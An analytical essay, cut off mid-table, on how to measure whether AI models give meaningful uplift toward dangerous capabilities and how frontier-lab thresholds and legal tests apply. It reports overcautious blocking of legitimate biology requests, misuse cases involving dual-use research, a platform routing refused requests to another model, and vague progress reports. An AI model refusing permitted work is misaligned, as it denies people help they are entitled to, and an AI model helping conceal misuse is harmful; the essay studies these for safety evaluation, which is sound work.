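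Staff estimates are higher still. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that their output with Mythos Preview was about four times what it would have been without it. Part of the gap between four times the output and less than twice the pace may be real, since producing more doesn't always bring results sooner. But METR's 2025 trial suggests that some of it may also be wishful thinking.

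### Better estimates

Graders could estimate the time saved without knowing which plans were made with AI. In their trial, Hong and colleagues mixed the laboratory samples from both arms before anyone assessed them. Developers could give graders a mixture of plans, including some that people wrote without AI and whose true working time is on record. If graders guess 25 days for a plan that took 10, they are probably overestimating the others too. Developers could then scale down the other estimates in the same proportion, so that 40 days becomes 16. They would need several plans with known working times, because graders may misjudge some kinds of work more than others.

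Developers can also ask for forecasts before a trial and score them afterwards. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts about the laboratory trial. Comparing their overall forecasts with the core-task results shows where they went wrong.

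| Quantity | Forecast | Result | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with internet only | 12% | 6.6% | 5.4 points |
| Success with models | 27% | 5.2% | 21.8 points |
| Uplift difference | 15 points | −1.4 points | 16.4 points |

The forecast for the internet-only arm was compatible with the result, since five successes among 76 people give a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 15%. The forecast for the arm with access to models was far above its interval of about 1% to 13%, so the forecasters' main mistake was to expect too much help from the models. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters of social science experiments also tend to overestimate effects. But one trial can't show how far to discount the next forecast, especially for newer models that avoid some of the old ones' mistakes. Scoring the same forecasters over several trials would show whose judgement to give more weight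 when there is no time to run another trial.

Estimates should include ranges. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", so readers couldn't tell whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97. A confidential version gave a central estimate slightly under two. The company suspected that this was too high, if anything, but accepted that the true figure might exceed two.

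METR spent 11 weeks examining the same question and published a range. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with results from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration, which is a share of the increase in pace and not of the research. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

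If all the graders assumed the same baseline, a range that covers only their disagreement would be too narrow. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 times when the baseline included models from other companies. A developer reporting the days of work a model saved could give one range relative to people with no AI and another relative to people with the previous model, along with the individual estimates behind each.

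## Judging whether the model mattered in a single case

When someone has done something dangerous with a model's help, an investigator has only that one case and no control group to compare it with. A trial of similar people with and without the model can still help, because their success rates put bounds on the probability that this person would have failed alone.

### The probability of necessity

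The probability of necessity is the chance that a success achieved with the model would not have happened without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how far a randomised trial can pin it down. If p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it, the limits are:

Lower bound = the larger of 0 and (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

Upper bound = the smaller of 1 and (1 − p₀) ÷ p₁

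In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% of those without. If a participant succeeded with a model, the chance that they would have failed without one is between about 20% and about 65%. The lower bound is the difference in success rates divided by the success rate with models (13.5 ÷ 68.8), and the upper bound is the failure rate without models divided by the same number (44.7 ÷ 68.8).

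The range is wide because two very different populations would produce the same trial result:

| Out of 100 people like the participants | Models hinder nobody | Models help and hinder as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed only with a model | 13.5 | 44.7 |
| Succeed only without a model | 0 | 31.2 |
| Succeed either way | 55.3 | 24.1 |
| Fail either way | 31.2 | 0 |

In both columns, 68.8 people succeed with a model and 55.3 succeed without one. The chance that the model was necessary for a given success is 13.5 out of 68.8 in one column and 44.7 out of 68.8 in the other.

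The same formulas give very different ranges for other pairs of success rates.

| Example | With | Without | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 20% to 65% |
| Core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0% to 100% |
| Ann's aspirin | 30% | 12% | 60% to 100% |
| The invented person and model | 60% | 10% | 83% to 100% |

The upper bound on the probability that the model was necessary drops below 100% only when the success rates with and without the model add up to more than 100%. Few people succeed at the most dangerous work, so a trial of it may show that a model was probably necessary for a success but can hardly ever show that it probably wasn't. For the four novices who finished the core tasks with models, the trial leaves any probability from 0% to 100% possible.

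Courts have often accepted a ratio above 2 as proof that an exposure probably caused a disease, because the lower bound is then above 50%. A ratio below 2 doesn't prove the opposite, as *Epidemiological evidence in law* points out in a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision. The ratio for cell culture is 1.25, yet the probability of necessity could be as high as 65%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge how hard it is for a judge to decide what is more likely than not when the best available answer is "between 0.4 and 0.8".

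### When the lower bound is exact

The lower bound is exact if the model never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, an assumption statisticians call monotonicity. It holds in the "hinder nobody" column above, where the probability of necessity is 20%.

A trial can refute monotonicity by finding a lower success rate with the model, but can't confirm it. There is reason to doubt monotonicity for language models, because they gave participants in the laboratory trial wrong materials for the cloning task. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) develops ways to estimate the exact probability under either monotonicity or an alternative assumption about independence, but notes that both assumptions may fail in practice.

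For a given net gain, the more people a model stops from succeeding, the more likely it is to have been necessary for those who succeed with it. The net gain in cell culture was 13.5 people in 100. If models stopped five people in 100 who would have succeeded, they must have helped 18.5 others succeed who would otherwise have failed, and the probability of necessity rises to 27%. To reach 65%, models would have had to stop 31 people in 100. That seems unlikely because participants got usable step-by-step instructions, so the true figure is probably nearer the bottom of the range.

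### Allowing for chance

These calculations treat the trial's success rates as exact, but the rates are estimates from 77 people with models and 76 without. The approximate 95% interval is 0% to 38% for the lower bound and 49% to 87% for the upper bound. A range that allows for chance in both bounds is therefore 0% to 87%.

With ten times as many participants and the same success rates, the range would run from about 13% to 71%. With unlimited participants, it would still run from 20% to 65%. Narrowing it further requires an extra assumption or a different kind of data.

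### Successes that would have come later

When the lower bound is above zero, it is also called the excess fraction or attributable fraction. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, Greenland (1999) warns that expert witnesses commonly present this fraction to courts as the probability of causation, and that the error has entered judicial precedents and legislation. These witnesses assume monotonicity and also overlook cases in which the exposure only made the outcome happen sooner.

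Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a group of soldiers exposed to radiation, 24 of whom develop leukaemia within 20 years. Without the radiation, 18 would have developed it in that time, so the excess fraction is 6 out of 24, or 25%. Perhaps the radiation gave leukaemia to six soldiers who would otherwise have escaped it and did nothing to the rest. But it may instead have brought every case forward by five years, so that six cases that would have appeared after the 20 years appeared within them. In that case, the radiation contributed to all 24. Counting cases at the end couldn't distinguish the two possibilities, even with a perfect comparison group.

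According to Höfler's *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (2005), courts also treat something as a cause if the event would have happened later without it. This matters for AI models because they often save time. In the laboratory trial, the six-day saving in cell culture was an average over everyone in the arm, with people who never succeeded counted as taking until the end. The additional successes alone could account for that saving only if they came about 44 days before the end of the eight-week trial, so models probably also sped up some people who would have succeeded anyway. The chance that a model enabled or hastened a particular success could therefore be well above 20%.

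A probability of necessity also needs a deadline. Suppose a group took one year to reach a dangerous result with a model and would have taken three without it. The model was necessary for success within two years but not within five. Greenland and Robins give the extreme example of rabies, which once killed everyone who developed symptoms but causes no excess deaths over 120 years, because all its victims would have died by then anyway. An investigator should therefore report the time saved alongside the probability.

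### Learning more about the person

Information about the person can narrow the range. Dawid and colleagues give an example in which a treatment doubles the recovery rate from 18% to 36%, so the probability of necessity is between 50% and 100%. Half of the patients have a characteristic, and among them the treatment raises recovery from 12% to 60%. Among the others it lowers recovery from 24% to 12%. The range narrows to between 80% and 100% for a recovered patient who has the characteristic, but widens to between 0% and 100% for one who lacks it.

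An investigator could use a novice's prior skills in the same way. In the internet-only arm of the laboratory trial, people who scored higher on nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.95, interval 1.11 to 3.44). Someone with a low score who succeeded with a model might therefore have been more likely than average to fail without it. But Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that the benefit of models depended on this score, and splitting 153 people into smaller groups makes each estimate less precise.

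Knowing how the model helps can also narrow the range. Suppose it helps only by getting people to choose the right method, which 25% do with the model and 2.5% without it. The success rate is 90% with the right method and 10% with any other. The overall success rates are then 30% with the model and 12% without it, the same as the recovery rates in the aspirin trial, but the range shrinks from 60–100% to 60–76%. These numbers come from Dawid and colleagues, who show that this kind of information can lower the upper bound but never raises the lower one. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends the approach to cases where researchers know only part of the causal structure.

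The record of the work may be even more useful. Suppose a novice fails three times, asks a model what went wrong, and succeeds on the fourth attempt. If 10% of similar people succeed at that point without a model and 40% succeed with one, there is at least a 75% chance that the novice would have failed the fourth attempt without the model. This comparison is sound only if the two groups were alike after three failures. Researchers could ensure this by randomly choosing who gets the model only after people have failed three times.

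Randomisation also makes trial participants different from attackers, who choose for themselves whether to use a model. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show how much can be learned from that choice. In a trial, 16 per 1,000 patients who take a drug die, compared with 14 per 1,000 who don't, so the excess fraction is only 12.5%. Outside the trial, 1,000 patients choose the drug and two die, while 1,000 similar patients avoid it and 28 die. At the trial's rate of 14 deaths per 1,000 without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken it. The people who avoided it already account for all 28, so both patients who took it and died would otherwise have lived, and the probability of necessity is 100%.

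A similar calculation for a model would need success rates at the same hazardous task, outside any trial, for people who choose to use models and people who choose not to. These rates would be very hard to collect because people who fail at something illegal rarely report it.

### When a textbook would have been enough

Suppose a novice needs one fact to complete a task and gets it from both a model and a textbook. Under the usual legal test, called the but-for test, the model is a cause only if the novice would have failed without it. The novice could have succeeded with just one of the sources, so neither counts as a cause, even though the novice would have failed without either. The same problem arises when evaluators remove only one of two duplicate messages. It also affects the probability of necessity, which is the but-for test expressed as a probability.

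The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deal with this by applying the but-for test under altered circumstances. If the textbook had lacked the fact, the novice would have succeeded with the model and failed without it, so the model is an "actual cause". By the same reasoning, so is the textbook. Their definition restricts which alterations are allowed, because otherwise almost anything would qualify. One restriction is that the novice must still succeed with the model when the textbook lacks the fact. Halpern's later, stricter version treats each source as only part of a cause.

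Now suppose the textbook stayed on the shelf, and the novice would have opened it only if the model hadn't answered. The model still fails the but-for test. But if we hold fixed that the book stayed closed, the novice would have failed without the model, so the model is an actual cause and the textbook is not. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier killed by machine-gun fire ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The gunfire caused his death, whether or not the shell would have killed him.

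Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this idea into a number, the degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of circumstances that would have to change before the outcome depended on the model. If the novice read both sources, removing the fact from the textbook is the only change needed, so k is 1 and the model's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

| What happened | But-for cause? | Actual cause? | Model's degree of responsibility |
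|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model had the fact | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| The novice got the fact from both sources | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| The novice used the model and left the textbook closed | No | Yes | 1 |
| The task needed one fact from each source | Yes | Yes | 1 |

Degrees of responsibility are not shares, because they need not add up to the whole result as Shapley shares do. In the last row, the model and the textbook each have a degree of 1, so the total is 2. The model's degree also depends on how many duplicates the novice happened to read. If the novice had read the textbook and ten websites that repeated the fact, the model's degree would fall to 1/12, even though its answer was just as good.

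All these tests require knowing what the novice read and would have done, which an investigator often has to guess. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the novice had read the fact in the textbook, and that they had no other source. In that case the model was certainly an actual cause, but there is only a 60% chance that it was necessary. Its average degree of responsibility is 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1, or 0.8. The 60% is the chance that withholding the model would have prevented the success. Actual causation and degree of responsibility describe the model's part in what happened.

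### What chat logs can establish

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. None of the accounts describes a completed weapon, so an investigator can ask only whether Claude was necessary for a smaller result, such as a plan or a draft.

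Chat logs are good evidence of who wrote what, but not of what the people could have written without the model. In one case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The application was for a specialised laboratory, whose staff might have written an equally good one in a few weeks.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models over several weeks. After reading the exchanges in detail, and knowing what those models can do, Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited and "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". That judgement is plausible, but Anthropic didn't compare the researcher with similar scientists working without Claude. Coming up with studies and designing them also isn't obviously clerical, and one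 good suggestion among thousands of messages could matter to an expert.

A third case closely resembles the textbook example. A platform serving dozens of researchers used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. So Claude may have been unnecessary even where it helped, and its logs wouldn't contain the other model's answers. Some of the platform's traffic also went through a service that kept no record of the content.

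Logs can also be misleading about the people involved. The account behind the grant application served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so an investigator could easily credit one person with another's knowledge. In another case, a researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

The order of events can reveal more than the content of any single answer. In a separate case about conventional weapons, a group returned to Claude within hours of an apparently failed field test to find out what had gone wrong. The timing shows that the group was consulting Claude about a real problem. If the group had then made a change that Claude suggested and the next test had succeeded, the evidence that Claude mattered would be much stronger, though an engineer might have found the same fault.

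| Question | What chat logs can show | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the idea come from the model? | Who mentioned it first in the conversation | Earlier drafts, notes and messages to colleagues |
| Did the person act on it? | Later messages that refer to it | Laboratory notebooks, dated files and samples |
| Did it work? | The person's own account | An independent check of the result |
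| Did the person have another source? | Occasional mentions of one | Search histories and other companies' logs |
| Would the person have succeeded anyway? | Signs of what they already knew | Results from similar people without the model |

Evidence about similar people is the hardest to get, because trials of laboratory work have mostly tested novices and these cases involved trained scientists. A trial with scientists would be feasible, though, for a harmless task such as writing a grant application. Suppose 95% of comparable laboratories could write a fundable application within a month with the model, and 90% could without it. The probability that the model was necessary would then be between 5% and 11%. If the deadline were one hour and nobody could meet it without the model, the probability would be 100%.

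## Using the measurements to decide whether a threshold is crossed

A developer deciding whether to release a model usually has no past incident to investigate, so it has to estimate how many people would attempt something dangerous with the model, how much more often they would succeed than without it, and how much harm each success would do. Uplift trials address only the second quantity, and current thresholds differ in which quantity they use.

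### What the thresholds ask

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them to cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team would not need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

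OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as enough to open unprecedented new ones. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. In cybersecurity, OpenAI instead considers total capability, such as whether a model can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

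Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Since April the framework has also tracked a lower level, for attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe. Amazon's threshold is material uplift beyond what people can get from public research and existing tools such as internet search.

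California's SB 53 leaves it to large developers to set capability thresholds, and requires them to publish those thresholds and explain how they assess them. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

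SB 53 excludes risks from information that people could find in substantially similar form in a public source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't use a rival's chatbot as proof that the information was already public. The exclusion also covers only information, not skill. Even if a textbook contains a procedure, it can't diagnose a novice's failed attempt. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model collects facts scattered across fifty papers, because each fact is public but the collection may not be.

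The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks developers to define risk tiers based on measurable capabilities and decide which tiers are acceptable. The weapons risks it covers include a model significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or significantly increasing the damage they could do.

| Threshold or rule | Quantity it names | Compared with |
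|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Help to people with basic training | No stated baseline |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Substitution for rare experts | The best models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Help to novices | The tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | Total capability | No stated baseline |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | Uplift that adds severe expected harm | No generative AI |
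| Amazon, weapons | Material uplift | Public research and existing tools |
| SB 53 | Material contribution to a catastrophe | Public sources other than foundation models |
| EU Code of Practice | Lower barriers or greater impact, in tiers | Left to the developer |

The same model could cross some of these thresholds and not others. A model that helps expert teams a great deal but still needs an expert to direct it provides large uplift without replacing anyone. Anthropic described Mythos 5 in much this way and judged that it fell short of CB-2. A trial of novices would provide evidence about CB-1 and OpenAI's High level for biology, but very little about CB-2.

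### Why a share of the credit can't settle a threshold

None of these rules depends on what fraction of a result belongs to the model. That fraction would be a poor test because it doesn't reflect how often the result happens or how much harm it does. In the invented example from earlier, the person succeeds 10% of the time alone, the model 20% and the pair 60%, and the model's Shapley share is 58%. If every rate were 1,000 times lower, the pair would succeed 0.06% of the time, but the model's share would still be 58%. Over 1,000 attempts, giving people the model would add an average of 500 successes at the original rates and half a success at the lower ones. The share would also be the same whether each success defaced a website or caused a pandemic.

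Shares can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose neither model can succeed alone. The first raises people's success rate from zero to 10%, so its share of the credit is 50%. The second raises the rate from 40% to 90%, so its share is only 28%, although it adds five times as many successes per attempt.

An uplift ratio has a similar weakness, and so does an uplift difference when nobody knows how many people would try. What a threshold for severe harm needs is closer to this:

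Additional successes = (attempts with the model × success rate with it) − (attempts without it × success rate without it)

Suppose 1,000 novices and five experts attempt something dangerous. A model triples each novice's chance of success, from 0.1% to 0.3%, and doubles each expert's, from 20% to 40%.

| Group | Success rate | Attempts | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
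| Novices | 0.1% to 0.3% | 1,000 | 1 to 3 | 63% to 95% |
| Experts | 20% to 40% | 5 | 1 to 2 | 67% to 92% |

The rise of 0.2 percentage points adds two successes, and the rise of 20 points adds one. If a single success would be a catastrophe, the last column, where the two groups are much closer, may matter more. These figures assume that attempts succeed or fail independently.

A trial would easily detect the experts' gain but almost certainly miss the novices'. The standard sample-size formula gives about 80 people per arm to detect the experts' rise from 20% to 40%, and about 7,800 to detect the novices' rise from 0.1% to 0.3%. Evaluators can't run a trial that large, so they have to test the individual steps and estimate how the gains combine.

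Trials also fix the number of attempts, but outside a trial a model may change how many people try. If it encouraged 500 more novices to try, the expected number of successes would be 4.5, and the model would have added 3.5 instead of two. Intelligence analysts and criminologists are better placed to estimate this change than people who test models. The estimate is often the least reliable number in the calculation, but leaving it out means assuming that the model has no effect on the number of attempts.

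### Moving baselines

When a developer releases a model every few months, small gains can add up to a large one. Suppose people succeed at a task 10% of the time with no AI, each of four releases adds 10 percentage points, and the developer's limit is a gain of 25 points. The third release brings the total gain to 30 points, which is over the limit, even though no single release added more than 10.

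| Release | Success rate | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Second | 30% | 10 points | 20 points |
| Third | 40% | 10 points | 30 points |
| Fourth | 50% | 10 points | 40 points |

No release comes near the limit when each is compared with the previous model, but the third release passes it when compared with the original baseline. This is a good reason to keep the baseline fixed, as Anthropic does for CB-2 with the models of 2023 and OpenAI does with the tools of 2021. Amazon's baseline could shift, because "existing tools" could come to include last year's models unless the company rules that out.

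Fixed baselines get harder to recreate as they age. Evaluators could instead add up the gains from successive trials, if all the trials used the same task and similar people. The errors add up too, though more slowly than the gains. If four independent trials each measure a gain of 10 points, give or take 10, the total gain is 40 points, give or take 20.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is safer when the new model is weaker. Anthropic judged in June that Claude Sonnet 5 didn't advance its capability frontier beyond its Opus and Mythos models, so a finding that those stronger models were below a threshold would also cover Sonnet 5, though any mistake in that finding would carry over too. A comparison with the trend is much less reassuring. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research was "in line with current trends". That ruled out a sudden jump,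 but a model can still cross a threshold through steady improvement.

Developers also change the thresholds. In March 2025, according to the change log in Anthropic's policy, the company added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic later replaced it with the present test, which is whether a model can substitute for rare experts, and revised that test's wording on 26 May 2026, shortly before releasing Mythos 5. The revision may well have improved the test, since its stated aim was to track the threat more closely. But two verdicts of "not crossed" under different wordings can't be read as a trend. A developer that changes a threshold could avoid this problem by judging its next model under both versions.

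### Risk that rivals have already created

If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a developer may argue that its own release adds little risk. The added risk is called marginal risk, and the main frameworks all allow this argument to some extent.

Google DeepMind considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models, among other factors, when deciding whether a release is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it considers the added risk probably low. OpenAI can lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

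Anthropic went further in February 2026 and rebuilt its policy around the problem. It had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Where models are capable enough to cross its threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic does promise to delay development if necessary, either when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk.

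The case for counting rivals' models is straightforward when a dangerous one is freely available and almost unprotected, because withholding a similar model would prevent very little harm and would deprive other users of its benefits. A careful developer that withheld its model might also lose the money and influence that let it do safety research.

However, every company can make the same argument about every other, so each release looks harmless while the total risk grows. A developer also knows far more about its own model than about a rival's, and has a commercial reason to think the rival's is just as dangerous. Two similar models can also pose more risk than one. Suppose each company's safeguards stop 90% of attackers, and an attacker who fails with one model tries the other. If the safeguards fail independently, the second release raises the proportion of attackers who get help from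 10% to 19%. If the first company's safeguards stop only 10% of attackers instead, the second release raises the proportion from 90% to 91%. Google DeepMind's reasoning therefore works when the rival's model has hardly any protection, but not when it is well protected.

The best compromise is to ignore rivals' models when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and consider them only when deciding what to do about it. Otherwise the public may never learn that the model is dangerous. Anthropic's rules come close to this. The company must acknowledge significant risks even when it adds little to them. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. These rules make arguments from marginal risk more visible and harder to use casually, but the people who apply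 the rules still work for the company or sit on its governing bodies.

### Acting on weak evidence

The evidence about a new model is usually thin, so a decision rule has to specify whether an uncertain result counts as crossing the threshold. One cautious rule is to compare the threshold with the upper confidence bound, the largest effect still reasonably compatible with the data. This can lead to the opposite conclusion from a significance test. Suppose the threshold is again 25 points, and two trials of different sizes both find success rates of 20% without a model and 32% with it.

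| People per arm | Gain | Approximate 95% interval | Statistically significant? | Gain above 25 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 12 points | −4 to +28 | No | No |
| 228 | 12 points | +4 to +20 | Yes | Yes |

The small trial finds no significant effect, yet the developer should treat the model as possibly over the limit. The large trial finds a definite effect but shows that the model is under the limit. An equivalence test would distinguish the two cases.

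A small study with no successes can still be consistent with a substantial success rate. In one of Anthropic's tests, none of the 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol. If the true success rate were 22%, that would still happen one time in twenty. All five teams that planned attacks with Mythos 5 left critical gaps, which would also happen one time in twenty if each team had a 45% chance of producing a plan without any. To rule out a success rate of 5% or more by the same standard, Anthropic would have needed 59 teams and no successes.

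How cautious to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If failing to protect a dangerous model would do 50 times as much harm as protecting a safe one, then protection that works is worth using whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 2%. Waiting for strong evidence of danger would mean leaving models unprotected when that chance is far higher.

But the upper-bound rule doesn't account for the harm that precaution can do. With no data, the upper bound on a success rate is 100%, so every untested model would count as dangerous. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology requests by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while continuing to bar work in areas such as virology and toxicology that could be used for good or harm. If most of the removed blocks had been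 mistakes, many biologists were denied help with legitimate work because the company was uncertain about the risk. The evidence required should depend on the response. The upper bound alone can justify filters that a developer can relax later, but a long pause in development should require stronger evidence.

Developers already follow an informal version of the cautious rule in some areas. In 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough help to require its stronger safeguards, so it released the model with them. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a new model, after earlier ones had reached only the High level. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

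Results also go out of date. Suppose a nine-month trial shows that a model's gain is at most 12 points. If the developer releases a new model every three months and each adds five points, the newest model's gain could be as high as 27 points when the result appears, which is over the limit. This mainly affects findings of safety, because a finding of danger normally still holds for stronger models. A developer can keep relying on a finding of safety for a while by showing that the new model does no better than the old one on quick tests without human participants.

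The usual answer is to add a safety margin, though nobody knows how large it should be. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that combines hardware with better methods. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to support a precise number. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model might reach the dangerous level before its next full assessment. It may adjust them or test more often if progress speeds up. Uncertainty about the right margin is a weak reason for having none, because that means choosing a margin of zero.

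### Anthropic's decisions on known and novel weapons

Anthropic has handled its two weapons thresholds differently. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make known weapons. It still treated the model as having reached CB-1, and did the same with Claude Opus 5 in July. These decisions were precautions and shouldn't be cited as proof that novices can make such weapons with the models' help. The null result of the largest laboratory trial doesn't contradict the decisions, because that trial used older models and couldn't rule out a doubling of the success rate.

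Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below the CB-2 threshold despite its doubts, and in September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In 2025, it had asked whether it could rule the capability out for Opus 4. If it had applied that test to CB-2, it might well have had to treat both Mythos models as over the threshold. The strongest evidence for doing so came from the crop-protection exercise with generalist and specialist teams.

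The higher threshold is also more demanding because its definition covers the whole route from designing a weapon to using it, so success at planning alone wouldn't meet it. The verdict may have mattered less to the public than it appears. Anthropic released the general version of the new model, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, and gave only vetted users access to the more permissive Mythos 5.1. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic commits to applying protections at least as strong as its present ones to a wider range of uses. Its recommendations for the industry go much further and would probably require securing models against theft by well-resourced attackers. That security would be the most expensive consequence of crossing the threshold, and Anthropic doesn't promise to provide it unilaterally.

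Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but criticised how Anthropic had reached that view. The decision depended heavily on subjective judgements from perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. One automated test may have understated the model's ability, because the reviewers estimated that the people it was compared with had two to ten times as many resources. The reviewers were most concerned that no independent group appeared to have checked the chemical and biological findings before release, although outside evaluators had examined other risks.

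Anthropic's system card partly answers the last point. It describes a general practice in which external evaluators test versions of the company's models and their input contributes to its decisions on risk, but it doesn't identify anyone who checked this verdict. The company's policy doesn't require such a check either. A full external review of a risk report is compulsory only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for AI research, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one in other cases. A model could therefore come very close to CB-2 or cross it without triggering an outside review.

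The reviewers' criticism is persuasive because outsiders could check the evidence fairly quickly if they had the plans, the graders' scores and comments, and the chance to ask questions. A second panel could also grade the same plans without knowing the first panel's scores, which would show how much the verdict depends on who grades them.

### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the only one here that explicitly asks how much of a change is due to AI. A model can cross it in two ways. The first is by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines by several conditions:

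- Progress in the overall capabilities of AI is running, or the company expects it to run, at twice the normal rate.
- The normal rate is the higher of two figures: the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- The doubling is plausibly due in large part to the automation of research or engineering, and not to more staff or computing power.
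- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If progress is measured by effective computing power, which normally grows ninefold each year, then doubling the rate gives an 81-fold increase (nine times nine) in a year. At 1.4 times the normal rate, the increase is about 22-fold.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the test concerns the progress of AI, not the output of its staff, which could double without doubling progress. Lines of code are an even weaker measure of that progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

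Under the wording Anthropic adopted in July, AI can make a very large contribution to progress without crossing the threshold. Suppose a shortage of chips would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools kept it unchanged. AI's uplift ratio is 2, because progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. The threshold is still not crossed, because progress hasn't sped up and there may be little reason to expect that it will. This choice is defensible for a threshold intended to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. But if the shortage ended, progress would immediately double with no further improvement in the tools.

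Anthropic reported that none of its models had crossed the threshold by September. It said Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and did not meet the acceleration test. It said much the same about Mythos 5.1, and METR's external testing was consistent with that. METR's October assessment of the company makes the acceleration test look much closer to being met, because METR estimated that the pace was about twice what it had been and tentatively attributed 80% of the increase to AI.

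Whether those numbers meet the test depends on how one reads "due in large part". The table shows what the pace would have been with only AI's part of the increase. As a simplification, it applies METR's 80% to each of its estimates.

| METR's estimate of the pace | Pace from AI's part alone | Has the total doubled? | Has AI alone doubled it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.08 times | No | No |
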